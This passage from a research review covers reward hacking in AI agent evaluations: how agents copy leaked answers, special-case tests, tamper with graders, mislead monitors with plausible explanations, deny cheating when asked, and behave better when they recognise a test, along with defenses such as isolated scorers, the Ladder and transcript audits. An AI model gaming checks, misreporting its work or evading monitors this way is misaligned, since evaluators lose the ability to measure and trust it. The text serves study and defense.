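In ImpossibleBench, models can pass only by cheating. Thaman instead gave 13 models tasks they could solve honestly, and used logs of commands and file accesses to classify their exploits. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

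| Exploit | Share of exploits | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Faking the results of required steps | 31% | Reading, if the agent learned from the checker what would pass |
| Using leaked answers or metadata | 24% | Reading |
| Tampering | 19% | Editing |
| Exploiting loose output checks, special-casing visible tests, or disrupting the evaluation | About 26% together | Mostly reading for the first two, neither for disruption |

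The paper is inconsistent about whether leaks or tampering came second. Ranking leaks second fits better with its statement that the top two categories made up more than half of the exploits. Either way, tampering accounted for only about a fifth of exploits, even though the agents could edit the evaluation code in the standard environment.

Tampering was one of the two most common exploits only for o1, o4-mini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose overall exploit rates ranged from 6.8% to 13.9%. The four models with rates between 0.6% and 0.9% mostly used leaks. This suggests that models that rarely cheat tend to do it by reading, but the evidence is weak because, with a few hundred scored attempts per model, a rate of 0.6% is only one or two exploits.

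Copied answers and faked work also had different outcomes in the final grading, which recalculated results outside the agent's environment. When o3 copied the precomputed list of records, the grader marked the task as correct because the records were right. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented metrics passed the visible checker but failed when the grader recalculated them on hidden data. A stricter checker catches an agent that has exploited a flaw but not one that has copied the right answer.

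Thaman also tried several protections one at a time. Removing unnecessary files from the agent's view cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.1%. Moving the grader outside the environment, protecting its files and checking outputs more strictly cut it to 3.8%. So limiting what agents could read helped almost as much as strengthening the boundary around the grader. Combining these with two other protections cut the rate to 0.8%, while task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Hiding these files did little harm to performance, unlike hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench, because honest solutions didn't need them.

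Difficulty seems to have opposite effects in the two benchmarks. The models Thaman tested exploited more on harder versions of the tasks, with o3 rising from 11.8% to 19.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%. In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. A likely reason is that Thaman's harder versions required more honest work but left the shortcuts unchanged, whereas in ImpossibleBench honest work never passes the tests, and a difficult codebase makes it harder to find a way to cheat.

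### Traces and lasting gains

Edits to test files are easy to find by comparing the files before and after a run, but gaming by reading takes more judgment to recognize. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had instructions to stop relying on outdated database settings, while the altered test required an outdated value. The model first wrote the correct code, then reversed it to pass the test and called the change backward compatibility. Another language model monitoring for cheating accepted this explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

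*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) had better results with short programming problems that agents could game by hard-coding test cases or editing the test files. It used held-out tests, a language-model judge, and a check for edited files to detect gaming. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added little. The check for edited files can't detect hard-coded answers.

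Rescoring with a clean scorer exposes many edits, but a mismatch between the two scores doesn't prove tampering. In Atinafu and Cohen's control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the reported and trusted metrics still differed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other.

The gains also differ in how long they last. Restoring a clean scorer removes the gain from an edit, and switching to new test items removes the gain from copying answers. A flaw in the checker keeps raising scores, even on new items, until someone fixes it. Submitted code that alters the results can survive both a clean scorer and new items, because it arrives again with every submission.

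| | Copying stored answers | Exploiting a flaw in the checker | Editing the evaluator | Submitting code that alters test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Find an answer for each item | Find one flaw, then reuse it | Make one change, given write access | Write one small file, if it runs alongside the tests |
| Maximum score | 100% if every answer is exposed | Up to 100%, depending on the flaw | 100% | 100% |
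| Traces | File accesses and copied values | Submissions that skip the real work | Changed files, or a mismatch with a clean scorer | An unusual file in the submission, with the tests unchanged |
| After someone restores the original evaluator | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains if the code still runs with the tests |
| On new tests | Gain disappears | Gain remains if the checker has the same flaw | Gain remains only if the edited evaluator scores them | Gain remains if the code still runs with the tests |

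## Choosing what to hide, lock or change

The builder of an evaluator has five main choices, listed here in the order it usually makes sense to take them, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, limiting feedback is pointless if the answer key is in the agent's workspace.

| Choice | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score outside the optimizer's workspace | Edits to the tests, the scoring code or the reported result | Copied answers, special-casing, flaws in the checker |
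| Remove answers and past solutions | Copying during the run | Answers memorized in training, special-casing of visible tests |
| Keep some tests hidden | Special-casing of visible tests | Working out hidden answers from scores |
| Limit feedback | Working out hidden answers from scores | Anything the optimizer can read directly |
| Draw new items | Old answers from any source | Flaws in the checker, knowledge of the grader's preferences |

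### Moving the scorer and removing the answers

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a simple way to score coding agents from outside the environment they work in. Each agent works in its own container, an isolated environment with no network. When the agent finishes, the container stops, and the host computer copies out the files and runs hidden checks on the copy in new containers. Stopping the original container first prevents any program the agent left running from changing the files during scoring.

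Locking the scorer takes extra computing time. Atinafu and Cohen found that scoring with clean external code lengthened the median run by 25% to 31% when agents were working on the task. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, all the protections together added only about 2%. They attribute the difference to working agents triggering more evaluations, and therefore more trusted checks. Running the trusted scorer only on the final submission would probably add much less time.

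NIST recommends deleting repository histories and other files that reveal solutions, and limiting internet access where the task allows it. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. Its cybersecurity evaluations still allow software installation and access to approved websites, because agents had made legitimate use of the internet to read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. Blocking all access would have understated those agents' abilities.

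### Deciding which tests stay visible

Hiding every test lowered honest performance in ImpossibleBench, so a builder may prefer to hide only some. NIST suggests adding held-out tests that check different values from the visible ones. On the slicing task, the agent could see the test that expects "ace", while the hidden tests used other strings and other steps. An agent that hard-coded "ace" would fail the hidden tests, but an honest agent would still know the expected output format.

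Hidden tests should check only what the task description asks for. Otherwise they also fail honest agents, as many tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

### The Ladder

Held-out tests still leak information whenever the evaluator reports a result on them. The Ladder reduces this leak by withholding small improvements. The organizer chooses a step size η, such as 2 percentage points. For each submission, the Ladder does the following:

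1. It calculates the accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. If this beats the last reported score by more than η, it rounds the accuracy to the nearest multiple of η and reports it.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the last reported score.

If the last reported score is 80%, a submission with 81.5% gets 80% back, and one with 82.7% gets 82%.

Blum and Hardt proved that after k submissions on n items, the reported score is very likely to be within a constant times (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy so far, however the optimizer chose its submissions. The reported score can rise only about 1/η times, so a short description can record when it rose and to what value, and the description-length bound applies. A smaller η makes the reports more precise but allows more rises, so the best η balances the two.

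With 100,000 items and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof limits the error to about 7 points after 400 submissions and about 9 after a million. With only 1,000 items, the limit after 400 submissions is about 34 points, only slightly better than the 37-point limit for 400 unrestricted yes-or-no answers.

The Ladder did much better than this in Blum and Hardt's simulated contest, where the majority-vote attack gained little against it. Each new record makes the next one less likely, and a thousand random lists set only seven or eight records on average, so the attacker has few useful lists to combine.

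That experiment used a version of the Ladder with no fixed step. Instead, each improvement must exceed one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. The proof doesn't cover this version, and an attacker can exploit it by changing two answers at a time. If both become right, accuracy on n items rises by 2/n, which exceeds the required margin of about 1.4/n. On 1,000 yes/no items, an attacker could start from random guesses and flip the answers in 500 separate pairs, one pair at a time. About 125 pairs would have both answers wrong, and correcting them would raise the score to about 75%. A fixed step of 2 points prevents this, because changing two answers moves the score by at most 0.2 points.

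The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest contestants. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the version without a fixed step produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. But the Ladder's protection applies to each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

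### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, is for an analyst who can read a training set freely but can only send queries to the holdout, such as a request for a model's accuracy. The organizer sets a threshold T, an amount of random noise, and a budget B for the number of times the analyst may overfit. Thresholdout handles each query as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
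2. If the two differ by less than T, give or take some noise, it returns the training answer.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and subtracts one from B.
4. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 4 points and a model scores 90% on the training set. If it scores 88% on the holdout, the analyst sees 90% and learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 70% on the holdout, the analyst sees roughly 70% and loses one unit of budget.

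The noise makes the answers differentially private, so with a large enough holdout, every answer is very likely to be within a chosen error of the truth until the budget, B, runs out. The number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with the square root of B. In theory, n items can support exponentially many queries, as long as fewer than about n² of those queries overfit.

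But the constants in the proof are enormous. For 1,000 queries, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the simpler of its two formulas requires about 7 million holdout items for each unit of budget. If the analyst fixed the 1,000 queries in advance, about 2,100 items would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones.

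The experiment used synthetic data with nothing to learn. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 items, and every item had a random yes/no label and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label by at least one standard deviation, and in the same direction, in both sets. About 500 attributes pass this check by luck. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier.

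With an ordinary holdout, this classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The majority-vote reasoning predicts almost exactly this figure, since an attribute that passes the check has an average correlation of about 1.53 standard deviations, and Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)) is 63%. The analyst mistakenly measured the classifier on the same held-out data used in selecting its attributes.

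When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose revealing even less. The analyst explores one part of the data freely and tests each idea on the holdout, which returns only pass or fail. After a few passes, the analyst stops using it. If a false idea has a probability of at most p of passing a single test, and the analyst tries up to s ideas and stops after k passes, the probability of accepting any false idea is at most

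s^k × p

For k = 1, this is the ordinary union bound. Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the analyst could have written the whole list of ideas in advance by assuming each would fail.

Suppose a classifier passes if it scores above 55%, and the analyst wants at most a 5% risk of accepting any classifier that is no better than guessing. For 1,000 attempts, the holdout needs about 2,000 items if the analyst stops at the first pass and about 4,700 if the analyst stops at the third. With no limit on passes, it needs about 139,000 by the same reasoning.

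Thresholdout uses up its budget when a result fails to hold up on the holdout, while the Generic Holdout does so when an idea passes. The Generic Holdout is therefore better suited to a search in which most ideas fail. It doesn't reveal how good a passing model is, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping a second, smaller holdout to measure that.

### A feedback budget

A builder can also decide in advance how much information about the test set may reach the optimizer. Rearranging the description-length bound gives the number of items needed for b bits of feedback, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ:

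n = ( b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ) ) / (2ε²)

For 50 bits and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 34.7 + 3.7, or about 38.3. Keeping the error within 5 points then takes about 7,700 items, and keeping it within 2 points takes about 48,000. The number of submissions that 50 bits covers depends on what the evaluator reports.

| Feedback | Submissions covered by 50 bits |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 3 |
| Score rounded to a whole percentage | 7 |
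| Pass or fail | 50 |
| Whether it beat the previous best, stopping after five successes | About 2,600 |

The last row goes so much further because only the positions of the five successes need recording.

Everything that depends on the test items counts toward the 50 bits, including error messages and advice from a colleague who has seen the results. A single per-item log on a test of 7,700 yes/no questions can reveal 7,700 bits, which is 154 times the budget. The budget is for cases where the builder cannot assume the optimizer will behave like an ordinary Kaggle contestant.

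### Drawing new items

When the budget runs out, the builder needs new items. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a system called ArxivRoll that creates a new private benchmark for each evaluation period and publishes it afterwards. The gap between a model's scores on public and private benchmarks in the same subject gives an estimate of contamination.

Writing new items takes a lot of work, and the builder also has to check that they are as difficult as the old ones. The replacement images for ImageNet did not match the originals in difficulty.

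### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions cost almost nothing, but they leave every route open. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how well they work. The researchers, from the AI security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles whose solutions are often available online. The agents could search the web and look around their own sandbox for flags or evaluation files. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts:

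- The baseline prompt did not mention cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to solve the task legitimately, without looking up the solution or reading the flag from the infrastructure.
- The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure, even for a correct flag.

A language model and a pattern-matching program audited all 1,518 records, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. The results leave out one model's 23 runs under the standard prompt, because that model mostly stopped without doing anything.

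| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Tasks passed by any means | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Kouremetis and colleagues apparently overstate the effect of cheating when they attribute the whole 15-point gap between the two baseline pass rates to it. Honest passes rose from 132 to 174 under the severe prompt, so the models could apparently have solved many of the tasks they cheated on. If 34.4% is their honest level, cheating inflated the baseline score by about 7 points. The claim that GPT-5.4's score was inflated fivefold has the same problem. Only 2 of its 10 baseline passes were clean, but it had 9 clean passes under the standard prompt and 7 under the severe one.

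It is less clear whether the prompts ever made cheating worse. In a shorter account with the same title, Kouremetis (2026) says that four models showed "backfire effects", but the full paper is more cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one cheated pass to two under the standard prompt, and Qwen3 Coder Next went from none to two under the severe prompt. Repeated runs can differ by about four tasks by chance, so these changes are weak evidence of an effect. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on 16 tasks under the standard prompt, up from 7, but its sessions were unusually long and the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It made no attempts under the severe prompt.

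The type of cheating also changed. Between the baseline and severe prompts, runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which agents searched the sandbox for answers rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the sandbox only after receiving a warning. The increase is small, but it suggests that builders shouldn't rely on a prompt to protect files they could remove.

Short instructions can also reduce special-casing. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 short programming tasks, each with an impossible test, and the model special-cased the test on 22 of them. Adding "This session is recorded." to the prompt cut that number to 6, and telling the model not to special-case tests cut it to 1. The model's honest pass rate on the original tasks did not change.

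Strict prompts may reduce cheating less on longer tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that replacing a looser prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Instructions can be too strict as well as too loose. CAISI had told agents in one security benchmark not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. The new prompt explicitly allows the download. NIST recommends stating all the rules that the evaluator intends to enforce, and no others.

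### Open and private tests

Secret tests are harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. Builders can keep a test partly secret. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes fully public data, public questions without labels, private data available to researchers, and closed proprietary sets.

The main argument for open tests is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. NIST notes that after SWE-bench repositories were found to contain future fixes, outsiders used the published records of leaderboard submissions to check how much the leak had affected the results. With a closed benchmark, they would have had to take the owner's word for it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that private tests shift authority to the curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring. A curator could choose questions that favor one model without outsiders being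 able to tell.

Private tests keep questions and answers out of training data and search results, at least for a while. In July 2026 NIST launched a program that evaluates models on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set addresses one of them. For example, an agent can still acquire answers during a run, and no builder can rule this out when releasing a benchmark. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers also sends the questions to the developer, so whether they stay secret after the first test depends on what the developer does with them.

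Publishing a test does not always spoil it. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with a public and a private part, compared 47 model configurations on both. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public part. This comparison could miss contamination that helped every model equally, because the public questions might then look easier. Even so, the check alone is reason enough to keep part of a test private.

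Some builders keep only the scored questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes its method, its results and unscored sample questions. Readers can see from the samples what kind of questions the benchmark uses, but they can't check the scored questions for errors.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose temporary secrecy instead, modeled on school science olympiads. The organizers publish the rules in advance but keep even the types of task secret. They encrypt the tasks and publish a hash of the encrypted file, so anyone can later confirm that the tasks did not change. Developers commit to one version of their model before the organizers run every entry on the same system. This prevents developers from testing dozens of variants on the exam and publishing only the best. Afterwards, the organizers release the tasks and scoring code.

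This seems the best compromise for important comparisons, because the secrecy lasts only as long as it is useful. It still requires trust in the people who write and store the tasks, because a hash can't show whether somebody leaked them. Outsiders can find faulty tasks only after the results are out, when correcting them may change the ranking. Every new exam also needs a new set of tasks.

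## Detecting gaming when the evaluator is intact

Checking the evaluator's hash and searching the log for edits can't reveal whether an agent read the evaluator, because reading leaves it unchanged. An agent can copy every answer and still pass both checks. Evidence of reading has to come from scores on new items, records of file accesses, shortcuts planted to catch agents that read the evaluator, or the transcript of the agent's work.

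### Testing again on new items

Suppose a model scores 90% on the 1,000 items of an old test and 84% on 1,000 new ones. An accuracy p measured on n items has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For the difference between two independent scores, the squared errors add:

√( 0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,000 ) = 0.015

The 6-point drop is therefore four standard errors. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of item, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 16,000 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 9 points.

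This rules out luck but does not establish gaming, because the new items may simply be harder. For example, an honest model might get 98% of easy items and 58% of hard ones right on either test:

| | Accuracy | Share of old items | Share of new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 98% | 80% | 65% |
| Hard items | 58% | 20% | 35% |
| Overall score | | 90% | 84% |

The honest model's scores are exactly those of the suspected one.

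A control model that cannot have seen the old items helps separate the two explanations. If it also drops by about 6 points, the new items are probably harder. If it scores 80% on both sets, that suggests they are equally difficult. The first model's drop is then still 6 points larger than the control's, but this difference is now only about 2.6 standard errors because the control's scores have sampling error too. Using several control models would make the comparison more reliable.

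If copying caused the whole 6-point drop, the model copied the answers to more than 6% of the items, because it would have passed some of them anyway. If it would have passed 84% of the copied items without copying, it copied the answers to 37.5% of all the items.

Re-testing on new items makes it hard to detect small amounts of score inflation. Near 90% accuracy, with 1,000 items in each set, two standard errors of the difference in scores are about 2.7 points. Detecting a one-point gap takes about 7,200 items in each set. A re-test also misses any gain that carries over to new items, such as one from a flaw in the checker.

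### Recording which files an agent opens

A file-access record is more direct evidence. Linux stores a last-access time for each file, but by default it does not update that time on every read, and an agent with enough permissions can reset it. A program that logs each access as it happens is more reliable, provided the agent can't alter the log.

Even a complete log covers only the monitored files, so it won't show that an agent found the answer on the web or memorized it in training. It also doesn't show whether the agent used a file it opened. An agent that searches its whole working folder for a word opens every file in the folder, including an answer key it never looks at again.

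### Planted shortcuts in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench

A builder can also plant an answer in the agent's workspace and check whether the agent opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method with text-based games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) applied it to the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

For each task, a script copied the reference solution and the tests into a folder called "admin" in the agent's filesystem. File watchers logged every access to the planted files, and the verifier collected the log after the agent finished. The agent could take two shortcuts, opening the solution or opening the tests, and both required only read access.

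Five models attempted every task under five prompts. The first prompt had no warning. The second warned of a possible "hacking vulnerability", and the third of a possible information leak. The fourth told the agent not to access files with solutions or tests, and the fifth told it not to read the contents of the admin folder. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent used at least one shortcut.

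| Model | No warning | Vulnerability | Leak | No solution or test files | No reading admin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

With Gemini excluded, the vague warning about a vulnerability cut the combined rate from 33% to 18%, and the warning about a leak cut it to 4%. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic, because a builder who knew about a leak could remove it.

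Gemini 3.1 Pro used the shortcuts more often after the vague warning, but the increase is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. In one of those runs, the model considered what "hacking vulnerability" meant and decided that applying the reference solution was valid problem-solving. GLM-5.2 had already run the planted scripts when it reasoned that the instruction in the most specific prompt prohibited reading them but perhaps not running them.

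Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking because the watchers detect only the planted shortcuts. However, the figures for unwarned agents may overstate deliberate cheating. The paper says the folder's README file indicates that agents should not explore the folder, but the README text printed in the paper only explains what the files are for. An unwarned agent that opened them therefore broke no explicit rule. The study also placed an answer in every workspace, so its rates do not estimate how often agents find answers on ordinary benchmarks, or how much their scores rise when they do.

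Under the vague warning, half of the first accesses to the folder came in the first quarter of the run. This suggests that many agents found it while exploring the workspace rather than turning to it as a last resort. But agents also used the shortcuts more on harder tasks, measured by how long models took to solve them.

Roth and colleagues tested four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted shortcuts and least often on ImpossibleBench. The ranking of models therefore depends on which shortcuts a benchmark offers.

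### Gray Swan's rates and models that recognize a test

More recent rates come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

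Each scenario ran five times, or about 125 runs per model. Astra's 0.8% is therefore about one run and Fable's 4.1% about five, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance.

The benchmark's headline rates combine the three kinds of cheating Faisal lists: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. They are therefore not rates of read-only gaming. Opening a forbidden answer file would probably count as crossing a boundary, but the one scenario Faisal describes does not involve reading an evaluator. In it, an agent had to free space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and the published descriptions don't identify which scenarios, if any, concern reading.

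A low rate is also less reassuring if the model behaves well because it has recognized the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post from November 11, describes an experiment with a planted shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." was added to the start of the prompt. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

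The experiment used only one environment and one added sentence, and peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The sentence may have made Fable 5.2 more careful simply by mentioning measurement, much as the notice about recording reduced special-casing in Ghosh's experiment. Either explanation makes it harder to use a planted test to predict how a model behaves when nobody mentions a test.

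The same post gives a reason to doubt that Fable 5.2 had simply become honest. The model almost never cheated on most environments in an unfinished benchmark of planted shortcuts. But on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with an accidental flaw, it moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the evaluator timed, and tailored its optimizations to the evaluation data. This is only one task, but the behavior is consistent with a model that avoids obvious traps and still exploits real flaws.

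In its audits, Anthropic examines a model's internal state for signs that the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

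### CAISI's transcript audits

Asking a model whether it cheated is easy but unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A *transcript* is better evidence. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that it contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, and its tool calls and their results.

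CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives three language models the same material for each run:

- the transcript;
- a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone;
- the official score and the intended solution.

Each reviewer rates its confidence in any cheating it finds from 1 to 10 and identifies the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every reported case of successful cheating.

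| Benchmark | Successful cheating by reading or fitting to tests | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found the flag or a walkthrough online: GPT-5 three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code: o3 twice | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without a general fix: o4-mini five times | 0.2% |

The percentages look small partly because they average over models that CAISI never caught. CAISI ran five models once on each SWE-bench task, for 2,490 runs in all. The five cases of fitting to the tests, all from o4-mini, are 0.2% of those runs but 1% of o4-mini's. These percentages are shares of all runs, including failed ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the much higher share of passes in which Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating on a selection of Cybench tasks. The models and instructions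 also differed.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in CAISI's Cybench audit tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

False alarms are a serious problem when cheating is rare. A reviewer that caught all seven SWE-bench cases but wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would raise about 25 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. CAISI therefore kept human reviewers. Because a person can dismiss a false alarm but can't review a case that was never flagged, CAISI also started with rules that were deliberately too broad, such as flagging every internet search, and then refined them.

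CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that three kinds of information made the reviewers more accurate. The reviewers had often misjudged security puzzles, where designers hide flags in many different ways, but did much better once they had the intended solution. They also struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions further reduced false alarms because the reviewers no longer had to guess what was allowed. CAISI gives no overall false-alarm rate, and NIST labels the cheating rates as lower bounds because the system may have missed some cases.

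Another audit, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), provides a partial check on this kind of review. It had three frontier models look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the verifier's code. A language-model judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. A manual check of the first 49 environments with a flagged run found no false alarms. But the agents had been told to cheat, so most accusations were likely to be right, and checking flagged runs can't show how many hacks the judge missed.

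CAISI recommends that evaluators share their transcripts, or at least a representative sample if they need to keep some test items private. CAISI discovered only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which its own runs allowed. It also asks benchmark builders to provide intended solutions in a form that review tools can read, though perhaps only on request, because published solutions can end up in training data.

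The right response to a confirmed case depends on how common cheating is. If it is rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators find and discard the affected runs by hand. If it is common, they can add an automatic judge to the scoring system to fail any run that breaks the rules. False alarms then do more harm, because each one lowers an honest agent's score.

### Telling cheating from debugging

Honest programmers read tests all the time. On the slicing task, an agent that reads the failing test and then implements slicing with a step has the same file-access record as one that hard-codes "ace", but only the first agent's program returns "adg" for "abcdefg" with a step of three.

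Testing on new inputs can't always reveal gaming, because if the agent copied a complete solution, it will work on those inputs too. The reviewer must then decide whether the agent was supposed to have the material it read. An agent may legitimately read tests supplied for debugging, but a reference solution left behind by mistake is not part of the task, even if no rule forbids opening it.

Some material is neither clearly harmless nor clearly the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 viewed later commits, including one that changed tests related to the bug it was fixing. CAISI found no run in which the model had viewed the official fix, and it did not count any of these runs as successful cheating. But the commits may still have helped, because a later test can reveal how the repaired program should behave.

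The runs that Roth and colleagues collected show how differently agents can use the same kind of file. With no warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 opened a planted test file containing a full reference implementation and matched its own program to it. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been warned about leaks, copied a reference solution in as its answer. The watchers flag both runs. Opus 5's disclosure is good evidence that it was not trying to deceive anyone, but its score is no better than Gemini's as a measure of unaided ability.

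In another run, Opus 5 had received the warning about leaks and was trying to recover the password to an encrypted file. Its first approach would have taken hours, so it consulted the reference solution for the method. It distinguished this from reading the answer in the tests, and then set out to reproduce the attack itself. But choosing a method was a large part of the task's difficulty, so consulting the solution went beyond ordinary debugging.

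A plausible explanation can mislead a reviewer, as one misled a monitor in ImpossibleBench. Several of a judge's accusations against Fable 5.2 looked like mistakes to peralice until a closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solution used. Reviewers should therefore check the agent's account against the submitted code.

When the transcript leaves doubt, the evaluator can remove the suspect material, such as a file, and rerun the task several times with a fresh agent. If the agent passed 9 of 10 runs with the file and passes 8 of 10 without it, the file probably made little difference. If it passes only 2 of 10, most of the original passes depended on the file, whatever the agent's reason for opening it. This works only for material that the evaluator can remove. The reproduction test by Bertran and colleagues fits better when a model trained on readable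 validation data, and the evaluator needs new test items when a model has memorized the answers.
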